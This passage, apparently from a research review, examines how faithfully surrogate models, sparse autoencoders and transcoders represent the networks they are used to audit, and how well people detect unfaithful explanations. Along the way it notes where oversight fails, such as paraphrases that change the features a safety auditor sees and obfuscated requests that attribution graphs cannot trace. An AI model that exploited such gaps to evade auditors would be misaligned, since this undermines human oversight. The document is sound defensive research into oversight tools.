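Suppose a surrogate and its network agree on 98 percent of 100,000 inputs and disagree on the other 2,000. If 1,000 of the inputs belong to a dangerous group, such as requests for help with making a poison, the surrogate could disagree with the network on all of them and still reach 98 percent overall. Someone who knows only the overall figure can't rule this out.

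The largest possible fidelity gap within a group of inputs is the overall gap divided by the group's share of all inputs, as with the fairness gaps in the previous section. To be sure of 90 percent fidelity in a group that makes up 1 percent of the inputs, an overseer would need 99.9 percent fidelity overall.

Disagreements will rarely be distributed this badly, but the usual ways of building surrogates neglect small groups. When the tree-building algorithm TREPAN decides where to add detail, it gives a node that receives 1 percent of the inputs and gets them all wrong the same priority as a node that receives half the inputs and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Any method that uses a limited number of rules to minimise total disagreement makes a similar trade-off.

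### Fidelity differs between groups of people

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how unevenly the errors of real surrogates are distributed across groups. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, then imitated them with LIME, SHAP, additive models and small decision trees. Overall fidelity was above 85 percent. The table shows how many percentage points the worst group's fidelity fell below overall fidelity for the neural networks.

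| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

(SHAP's scores add up to the network's output by design, so it showed no gap until the researchers restricted it to a few features.)

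Most of the large gaps come from the law student dataset, so they aren't evidence that surrogates usually fail some group badly. But nobody could have told from the overall scores which dataset had the problem.

A surrogate isn't always least faithful for the minority group. On the census data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the worse group was only 6.9 points below the average. That group must therefore contain about two-thirds of the people, which points to men, who outnumber women by about two to one in these records. A likely reason is that the network predicted high incomes much less often for women, so a surrogate could match it for most women by always predicting a low income. High fidelity for a group may mean only that the network makes the same prediction for nearly everyone in it.

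A surrogate can also make many errors on individuals and still closely match the model's average gap between two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate's error about the gap in average output between two groups equals the difference between its average signed errors on them, where errors in opposite directions cancel. For LIME on the census data, that difference was 0.8 points. An auditor using this surrogate would have got nearly the right answer about how much better the network treated men on average, but would have predicted individual men's results much less accurately.

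Refitting LIME with extra weight on the inputs it had got wrong narrowed the gaps in fidelity between groups on three of the four datasets, though differences of one or two points often remained. Giving each group equal numbers before fitting a decision tree did little overall and made one gap much larger. An overseer who cares about a particular group therefore still has to measure fidelity within it.

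### Fidelity near a single input

A local surrogate can fit poorly near the input it is supposed to explain, even when it fits well overall. In Burger's synthetic test, the surrogates' squared error was 74 percent lower overall than that of always guessing the network's average output, but only 26 percent lower close to the explained input. Only 4.3 percent of the test points were close to that input, while 78 percent were in the outermost region, where the surrogates did best.

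Fidelity also depends on the data used to fit the surrogate, since ordinary inputs can be unfamiliar to a surrogate fitted to strange ones. In another of Burger's experiments, the audited model was a forest of decision trees that made predictions about people in census records. A detector of unusual records flagged 36 percent of LIME's altered copies, compared with 10 percent of real records. On real people similar to the one explained, surrogates fitted to LIME's copies had a mean squared disagreement with the forest of 0.017, compared with 0.006 for surrogates fitted to real neighbouring records. The two procedures differed in several ways, so the strangeness of the copies may not be the whole cause.

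### Simplified networks on new structures

The groups in the census and law-school data were present when researchers fitted the surrogates, but *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) examined kinds of input that had been absent. Each surrogate was a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with one part simplified and the rest unchanged.

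They trained the transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "( [ ] { } )", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The test was to predict a closing bracket whose partner was at least ten positions back, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The transformers were perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75 percent accurate on strings with deeper nesting than any in the training data.

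The researchers simplified the second attention layer, which the network uses to find the open bracket. At each position, the layer computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at each earlier position. The better the match, the more information the layer takes from that position. There were three ways of simplifying this:

- **Dimensionality reduction** keeps only the few directions in which keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings.
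- **Clustering** replaces each key or query with the nearest of a few typical ones from the same strings.
- **One-hot attention** takes all the information from the single best match and ignores the rest.

A surrogate that reduced the network's keys and queries to four dimensions made the same prediction as the network on nearly 100 percent of familiar patterns. On new patterns, the network still performed almost perfectly, but the surrogate often disagreed with it. A surrogate made by clustering had the same problem. An overseer who relied on either surrogate would have underestimated what the network could do.

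This seems to happen because the strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is often enough for familiar strings. On new strings, the network also needs finer distinctions of depth. The simplification drops these because they account for less of the variation in the training strings. Even with eight dimensions, the surrogate did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the network often succeeded.

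The surrogate with one-hot attention matched the network well on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting. In very deep strings, the network often gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave some to wrong ones, which spoiled the prediction. The surrogate attended only to the bracket with the most attention, so it predicted these cases correctly, and an overseer relying on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy on deeper nesting.

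Either mistake could matter for safety. A surrogate that understates a network's abilities might miss a dangerous one that appears only on new inputs, and a surrogate that overstates them gives false assurance that the network will keep working. Agreement on familiar patterns was high in both cases, so it couldn't have shown which mistake to expect.

Friedman and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on Java, simplified one attention head (a separate unit within an attention layer) at a time and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models' agreement with the originals was consistently lower on the new languages. The drop was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same piece of code. For one head, agreement on these words fell from 75 percent in Java to as low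 as 61 percent in another language. Java with deeper nesting caused no clear drop, perhaps because real code gives other clues to which bracket comes next.

These were small networks with one component simplified, so the figures don't carry over directly to a surrogate of a whole language model. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying several components at once could widen the gaps. Fitting surrogates to a wider range of inputs might help, but a surrogate can still miss a feature that is weak in the data. If it instead uses a feature that correlates with the one the network uses, its outputs will differ from the network's when the correlation breaks.

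### What random testing can guarantee

Random testing can still support some firm conclusions. Let *e* be the probability that network *f* and surrogate *g* disagree on an input from the test distribution. Take any event *A* that depends on the output, such as "the bank refuses the application". Whenever the two models agree, the event happens for both or for neither, so its rates can differ only because of the disagreements:

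| P( f(x) ∈ A ) − P( g(x) ∈ A ) | ≤ e.

If the five loan rules refuse 30 percent of applicants and the fidelity gap is 6 percent, the network refuses between 24 and 36 percent. This bound is useful for common events but much less useful for rare ones. Suppose a chatbot's surrogate never gives instructions for making a poison, and the fidelity gap is 0.1 percent. The chatbot could still give them in one conversation in a thousand, or 1,000 times a day if it has a million conversations daily.

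An auditor can bound *e*, the rate at which the models disagree, by comparing them on random inputs. The chance of *n* independent inputs showing no disagreement is (1 − e)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1 percent and *n* at 3,000, this is just under 5 percent. After 3,000 queries without a disagreement, the auditor can therefore put *e* below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The surrogate has to stay fixed during the test. If someone repairs it after finding a disagreement, rerunning the same inputs doesn't establish this bound.

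An approximately faithful surrogate will usually disagree with the model on some inputs. For the loan rules, which had 60 disagreements in 1,000 inputs, the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit on *e* of about 7.4 percent.

The guarantee weakens when the network meets different inputs from those in the test. If no input is more than *k* times as likely in use as in testing, each disagreement can count for at most *k* times as much, so

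probability of disagreement in use ≤ k × e.

With *k* = 100, a bound of 0.1 percent in testing becomes 10 percent in use. To lower the bound in use to 0.1 percent, the auditor would need about 300,000 queries without a disagreement. If *e* could be as high as 1 percent, the bound in use is a useless 100 percent.

The same bound applies to the dangerous group from the start of this section. The group makes up 1 percent of the inputs, so looking only at its members makes each of them 100 times as likely. With 2 percent disagreement overall, the bound for the group is 200 percent, which is no limit. But an auditor who can name the group can sample from it directly, and 3,000 clean queries are then enough for the 0.1 percent bound within the group. A random sample would need about 300,000 inputs to include 3,000 from the group.

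No finite *k* exists if people use the network on inputs that could never have come up in testing. The new bracket patterns were such inputs, so no number of tests on familiar patterns could have guaranteed fidelity on them. An attacker who searches for an input on which the surrogate is wrong creates a similar problem, because that input may have been extremely unlikely in testing.

Local surrogates are especially hard to check because each one covers only a small region of inputs. If a region contains one input in a million, an auditor who relies on ordinary traffic would need about three billion inputs to collect 3,000 from it. Without a check, a company could make up its explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who pool a model's decisions and local explanations and check whether they are consistent. It proves that this can take an extremely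 large number of queries, especially when inputs have many features, and that a key factor is how local the explanations are.

### Exact copies and proofs

If a surrogate is identical to the audited model on every possible input, *e* stays zero however the inputs change. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to build such copies for forests of decision trees. Each tree in a forest splits features at certain thresholds. Together, these thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest gives the same output everywhere inside a box. The algorithm finds the smallest tree that gives the correct output in every box by solving the problem for small regions and combining the solutions.

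The number of boxes grows quickly. Ten features with nine thresholds each make ten billion boxes, although the algorithm can avoid much of the work. The problem is NP-hard, but Vidal and colleagues still found provably smallest trees for a range of real datasets. Vidal and Ferry add that solvers for a related class of hard problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, so the practical limit on problem size may keep rising.

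An exact copy isn't necessarily readable. In the worst case, its depth equals the combined depth of all the trees in the forest. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that these copies can grow too large to interpret and contain many regions that don't help classify real samples. Vidal and colleagues also say that exact faithfulness usually can't be achieved for neural networks.

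An inexact account of a neural network can still support a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. By studying the weights, they found that the networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copied the numbers that got the most attention. This description of the networks is good but not perfect.

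To turn the account into a proof, the researchers let the parts of the network it didn't explain take whatever values would do the most harm, and counted an output as correct only if it stayed correct under those values. The resulting accuracy is a guaranteed lower limit on the real network's accuracy. Any gap in the account lowers this limit but doesn't invalidate the proof.

| Method | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
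|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into three parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of how it works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

Networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since an accurate, simple explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof.

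But the guarantees allow far more errors than the networks make. Of the 16.8 million possible inputs, the 95.3 percent bound allows errors on nearly 800,000, while the networks get about 13,000 wrong on average. Worst-case errors also compound. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices inside the network separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the bound useless. These networks had only one layer, and a modern language model has many more places for such errors to build up. A proof about a language model would also first need a precise definition of correct behaviour, which is much harder to write for "does not help with poisons" than for finding the largest of four numbers.

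### Certificates for replacement networks

Two papers from 2026 aim to provide guarantees about replacement networks in real language models. A later section covers the use of these networks in audits. The most common kind, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites a model's internal numbers at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People or other models then label the features.

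Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, put the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original numbers at one layer and run the rest of the model as usual. They then bound the original model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by adding up

loss with the reconstruction + average change in loss + penalty for missing features + sampling margin.

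The missing features are those that a new text needs but that never appeared in an earlier sample. The better the autoencoder preserves the model's predictions, the closer this total is to the model's real loss. A certificate counts as informative if the loss it certifies is lower than the loss from giving every token (a word or piece of a word) the same probability. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, that baseline is about 17 bits.

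At layer 30 of this model, the certificate was 7.9 bits, while the model's measured loss was 5.3. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, no amount of test data could bring the certificate below 17 bits. Errors at early layers grew much more as they passed through the rest of the model.

Beating a uniform guesser is very easy. Layer 30 passed even though the original model and the version with the reconstruction agreed on the most likely next token only 67 percent of the time. Layer 20 also passed, with 36 percent agreement. Passing is therefore weak evidence for trusting an autoencoder, although failing is a good reason to distrust one. The certificate also covers only average loss on text like the test text, which was English web pages, so the reconstruction could be entirely wrong on rare dangerous requests without changing that average much. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make no claim about whether the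 features' labels are right.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines worst cases instead of averages. In its example, a safety auditor blocks a request because the active features describe cultivating a pathogen. When the request is slightly reworded, the most active features describe workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

One study tested five families of small open models by replacing one word in a sentence with a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of an autoencoder for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the overlap was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical, which corresponds to only eight or nine of the original features remaining in the top 20. For the other replacement networks, the overlap in the worst layer was between 0.37 and 0.70.

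Ladner and Althoff get a guarantee by collecting the internal values that different paraphrases produce at a layer and enclosing them in a continuous region. A verification program then computes an upper limit on how far the replacement network can differ from the part it replaces, anywhere in that region. A separate search for bad cases gives a lower limit, so the largest possible difference in that region lies between the two.

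In GPT-2, both limits rose in the later layers, while in Llama-3-8B the later layers were easier to certify. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Ladner and Althoff bound the size of the error where it occurs, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure its effect on the final prediction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also found little difference between layers in GPT-2, so an auditor can't assume that later layers are safer in general.

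Retraining an autoencoder with the worst-case error as part of its objective reduced the verified limit by about 90 percent. It also left only about 14 features active on average, making the result easier to read. But of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, the program could prove for only two or three that they would stay among the most active for every input in the region.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this mostly to the language model, which changed its predicted next token on 21 percent of the one-word paraphrases. A faithful replacement network should change its features when the model's computation changes, so unstable features don't always mean the replacement is unfaithful. But the prediction stayed the same on the other 79 percent, so it's not obvious that the model's instability explains the loss of nearly all the features. The verification program may also be too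 conservative to prove that more features survive.

The limits apply to one layer at a time, and only in the region around the paraphrases that the researchers collected. A guarantee for the whole model would require each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer could produce. For the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small. Even with a small error, a replacement network may lack features an auditor needs, because a network with too few features may have none for a dangerous concept. Ladner and Althoff suggest a partial warning sign, an error that stays large however much the replacement is trained.

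## Do people notice when a surrogate is wrong?

Someone reading the five loan rules can't tell which applications the rules get wrong, even if they know the overall fidelity score. They can only look for signs of trouble, such as a rule that makes no sense or a decision that the rules don't predict. Few experiments have tested whether people notice such signs in a surrogate, but several have varied how accurate an explanation is, or how much of a model's workings people can see, and measured what people did.

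### Confidence falls more slowly than understanding

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people looked at jagged curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The AI's label depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap was meant to show participants where to look. The heatmap matched that stretch exactly for some participants, but for others it was shifted so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the stretch. All the heatmaps looked equally neat. Everyone saw the AI's label after each of the 20 practice curves, so people with a misplaced heatmap had some evidence that something was wrong.

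| Heatmap in the right place | AI's label predicted correctly | Named the real pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50 percent. People with an exact heatmap scored 19 points above that, and people whose heatmap was 70 percent right scored only about 4 points above it. (The difference between the top two rows could be chance.) People's feeling that they understood the AI fell much less. With an exact heatmap, 59 percent agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 40 percent at the 70 percent level and 37 percent at the lowest.

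Participants who rated an exact heatmap highly also tended to predict a little better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but this relationship mostly vanished with the less accurate heatmaps. This may be one reason users' ratings did not predict helpfulness in Hase and Bansal's study. It also means that readers can't rely on a feeling of understanding to detect a bad explanation.

The percentages measure how much of a heatmap was in the right place, not how often a surrogate matches a network, so they don't show what level of fidelity is safe.

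### Does trust follow fidelity?

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an experiment with 327 participants, 286 of whom gave valid responses. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time, depending on the condition. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. The table gives participants' average trust, measured with a 19-item questionnaire.

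| Classifier's accuracy | Decisive words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the fidelity of the highlights did. Random highlights lowered trust in the middling classifier, which made three or four visible mistakes in 15 tweets, but they lowered trust in the accurate one no more than faithful highlights did. Seeing the classifier make mistakes seems to have led people to examine the highlights more critically.

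Participants also confused accuracy with predictability. The worst classifier almost always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so it was just as predictable, but they rated it much less predictable. An overseer who makes the same mistake could overlook a surrogate that describes a bad network well.

Faithful highlights also had a drawback. When the accurate classifier was wrong, participants who saw its decisive words abandoned a correct label in 36 percent of the possible cases, compared with 17 percent for random words and 6 percent for no highlights. Each person had only about one chance to make this mistake, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous, so the exact figures mean little. But the direction fits a 2021 study by Bansal and others, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct (summarised in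 *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso, 2026). *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that people had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but that explanations didn't significantly change it.

Explanations made of random words are also easy to recognize as bad. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept an unfaithful explanation that looks meaningful. The law students trusted a biased bail model after reading a surrogate that left out race and gender, which suggests that many people would.

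### Noticing a bad explanation doesn't always help

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They used a quiz to classify 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts. The AI was right about six of the birds and wrong about the other six, and half of the explanations in each group were wrong. Some participants were given three similar photographs as an explanation, which the researchers counted as wrong if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI had named.

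| Participants who saw photographs | Photographs matched the advice | Photographs didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 29% | 57% |
| Experts who dropped a wrong answer for right advice | 56% | 40% |
| Non-experts who kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 4% | 6% |
| Non-experts who dropped a wrong answer for right advice | 91% | 65% |

Both groups evidently noticed the mismatched photographs, since they followed correct advice less often when they saw them, though for the experts this difference could be chance. The experts also resisted wrong advice more often when they saw them. But the mismatch was equally common with correct and wrong advice, so people couldn't use it to decide which advice to reject. Noticing it helped the experts when the advice was wrong and probably hurt them when it was correct.

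An explanation that Morrison and colleagues counted as wrong could still be faithful, because they judged the photographs against the AI's answer, not against how the AI reached it. The software chose the photographs whose features, as extracted by an image model, were most similar to those of the bird being identified. Photographs of three different species might therefore accurately reflect the AI's difficulty in classifying the bird.

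Other participants read a sentence describing the bird, and wrong sentences made much less difference. When the advice was right, non-experts switched to it 89 percent of the time with a correct description and 86 percent with an incorrect one. A description that gives a species a grey head it doesn't have is a harder error to notice than a photograph of the wrong bird. A rule list is more like the sentence than the photographs, so people may also miss errors in a surrogate that takes this form.

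Wrong explanations may also harm people's performance after the advice ends. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a study by Spitzer and others in which wrong explanations of architectural styles left people worse at identifying the styles on their own afterwards.

### Visible workings can distract from a mistake

Even a perfectly accurate description of a model can make people worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices using a linear model. Some workers saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Every version gave the same prediction for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers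 presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 workers each guessed the model's prediction, saw the real one and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. Workers who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing the predictions. The reported test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups. However, on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than workers with a hidden eight-feature model did, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

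The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. Workers who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than workers who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 workers and prices a tenth as high. By the same kind of calculation, the harm was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. That is much smaller than the gain in prediction, but it came in the case where the model most needed correcting. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far workers departed from the model in either experiment.

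Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula overloaded people, who then failed to notice the odd layout. They also suspect anchoring, because workers had just written down a guess at the model's prediction. Workers who saw the formula could calculate the inflated prediction, while the others apparently assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout and guessed lower.

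The fourth experiment, with 800 workers, left out the guessing step. Workers who saw the formula still corrected the model about 0.35 standard deviations less, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. Half of the workers got a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, the harm from seeing the formula vanished for one odd apartment and shrank to a size that chance could explain for another. This is consistent with overload, but because the warning named the odd feature, the experiment mainly shows that people correct the mistake better when told what is odd.

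The formula was the model itself, so people had no approximation errors to notice. A surrogate could distract its reader in the same way, and it is often least faithful on unusual inputs.

### How data scientists miss the signs

A reader may misread a surrogate, read it correctly but treat it as the network itself, or find its explanation so plausible that they stop looking further. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports that data scientists using two popular tools did all three. One tool plots the curves of an additive model, and the other charts SHAP scores, in this study for a model made of decision trees. Neither is a surrogate in the strict sense, but people read the charts for the same purpose as they would a surrogate.

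In a survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant. The figure was 1.9 percent for the other two kinds of chart. About half the respondents did not understand the charts at all, although everyone had access to a tutorial.

The survey also tested whether people would blame the explanation or the model. About half of the respondents saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but just as confident that the explanations were reasonable. They apparently noticed a problem but blamed the model instead of the explanation. Someone who made the same mistake with an unfaithful surrogate would suspect the model of a fault it didn't have. If the surrogate looked more sensible than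 the model really was, they would trust the model too much.

Respondents also missed errors because they could think of plausible stories to explain what the charts showed. One used a rearranged chart to explain why a married, college-educated person would have a high income, and concluded that the model made sense. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, and rearranging the names made no significant difference to these ratings. Respondents with more experience of machine learning gave lower ratings.

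Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with a dataset and model that contained six common problems. On average, participants found 2.5 of them, yet rated their understanding of the charts explaining the model at 5.6 out of 7. For example, the researchers had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four participants questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

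Neither part of that study had a group without tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included one in an experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Participants given static charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those given no interpretability tool, and their answers about the data and model were 17 percent less accurate. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, or accepting the first answer that seems good enough. Experience with machine learning didn't protect participants from this, so the lower deployment ratings that experienced people gave in the 2020 survey are less reassuring.

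### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Some evidence supports asking people for their own judgement first. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, about 1,000 workers estimated every price before they knew they would see a model. Seeing the model's formula afterwards did no detectable harm. But every group judged first, so the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments, and this one also left out the step in which workers guessed the model's prediction. Judging first is not enough by itself. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants had already labelled each tweet, and some still adopted the classifier's errors. Morrison and colleagues' non-experts had already named each bird, yet they abandoned nearly all their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

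The red warning is better supported, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned who saw it. A program could give a similar warning for a surrogate by flagging inputs unlike those used to fit it. But the researchers knew which apartments were odd, whereas an automatic detector would miss some unusual inputs and flag some ordinary ones. The researchers also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but did not test this.

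Morrison and colleagues found no difference in how people relied on advice when its explanation was worded cautiously ("might be") rather than confidently ("definitely"). In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, interactive tools demanded more effort, and people still settled for inaccurate answers. The six law students who explored the bail model interactively did better, but they are too few to outweigh this result.

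Giving people something to check looks more promising. Lumbroso reports that Kim and others (2025) found that explanations from language models raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that a source to check or a visible inconsistency helped people tell the two apart. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier work. When advice was right but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the advice. They questioned the advice more when a picture and a text contradicted each other.

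None of these experiments told people how faithful the surrogate was in each region or showed them cases where it disagreed with the network. Both would be easy to test with the loan rules. One group of examiners could see only the overall fidelity of 94 percent, while another also saw that fidelity was 60 percent for self-employed applicants. A third group could see a handful of real applications that the rules approve but the network refuses. The researchers could count how many examiners in each group asked for further tests before approving the network. The real applications might well work best, because examiners can misread a percentage as easily as a chart, while each of these applications directly shows a case the surrogate gets wrong.

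## Do interpretable replacement networks help auditors of language models?

An examiner can read the five loan rules in a minute, but a replacement network for a language model may have 30 million components. The auditor, now often another language model, therefore looks only at the few components that a particular text activates. How much the network helps depends on how closely it follows the original computation and how the auditor uses it.

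### Training and labelling features

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom stands for a single concept, apparently because the model has more concepts to represent than numbers to hold them. Sparse autoencoders deal with this by rewriting the list in terms of *features*. Researchers train one as follows:

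1. Run the language model on a lot of text and record the activations *x* at one layer.
2. Compute how active each feature is, a = σ(Wx), where W is a table of adjustable weights and σ turns weak values into zero.
3. Build a reconstruction x̂ = Va, where V holds the list of numbers that each feature contributes.
4. Adjust W and V to make ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × (penalty for active features) as small as possible.

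This is the same trade-off between disagreement and complexity that governs a rule list, except that complexity now means the number of active features.

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate a step in a language model's computation rather than redescribe the model's state. Each layer of the model usually contains a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The transcoder reads the activations that enter this block and learns to produce the ones that come out.

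In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP output at their own layer and at every later one. Its reconstruction for layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = V(1→ℓ) a(1) + V(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + V(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

and training reduces the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku, of which an average of 88 and 235 were active on each token. The remaining reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent and 21.7 percent.

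A low reconstruction error doesn't mean the features are right. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on a test model with known features. The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01, but its features had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.47.

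Training produces features without labels. To label one, researchers look at the passages where it is most active, the tokens it makes more likely and the other features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. People still mislabel features, though. In a study of two-digit addition, the researchers at first took a feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could catch this mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 possible problems. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a similar mistake about a refusal feature could easily go unnoticed.

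### From transcoder to replacement model

The simplest replacement model swaps every MLP's output for the transcoder's reconstruction and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Errors build up, partly because the later layers of the transcoder receive activations unlike those in its training. With the largest transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts.

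That figure excludes easy cases, since Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. By contrast, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement between a model with 0.6 billion parameters and its replacement, on a narrow set of prompts. As with the loan rules, readers need a description of the inputs to interpret either figure.

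How faithful a replacement appears also depends on how fidelity is measured. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) evaluates both how well a replacement reconstructs each MLP's output and how well it works as a whole. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs about as well as simplified versions of the model's own neurons did. But when the replacements ran as complete models, the transcoders' predictions were further from the original model's than those of any neuron-based version.

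To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact copy, called a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. Also record the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations.
2. Hold the patterns and factors fixed, and replace the MLPs with transcoder features.
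3. At every layer and token, compute the error term e = y − ŷ, the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction.
4. Add each error term back.

Because ŷ + e = y, the local replacement model gives exactly the original output on this prompt. This agreement is not evidence that the features are good. A transcoder that always produced zeros would match just as well, since the error terms would then equal y.

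A better measure is how much of the output the features account for. The researchers draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly each feature or error term contributes to later features and to the output. In one example, 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from unexplained error terms. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important parts. This usually cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth but loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

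Some graphs miss the part of the computation an auditor would care about. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but they couldn't trace why, because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term. This kind of input was probably rare in the transcoder's training data. In another case, Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified it, because that step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed.

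### Testing the graph on the original model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation obtained this way primarily explains the substitute. Researchers therefore use the graph to make a prediction and test it on the original model. They strengthen or suppress a feature, insert the change into the original model's activations, and see what it outputs. For example, if they swap a Texas feature for a California one, a model that would have named the capital of Texas answers "Sacramento".

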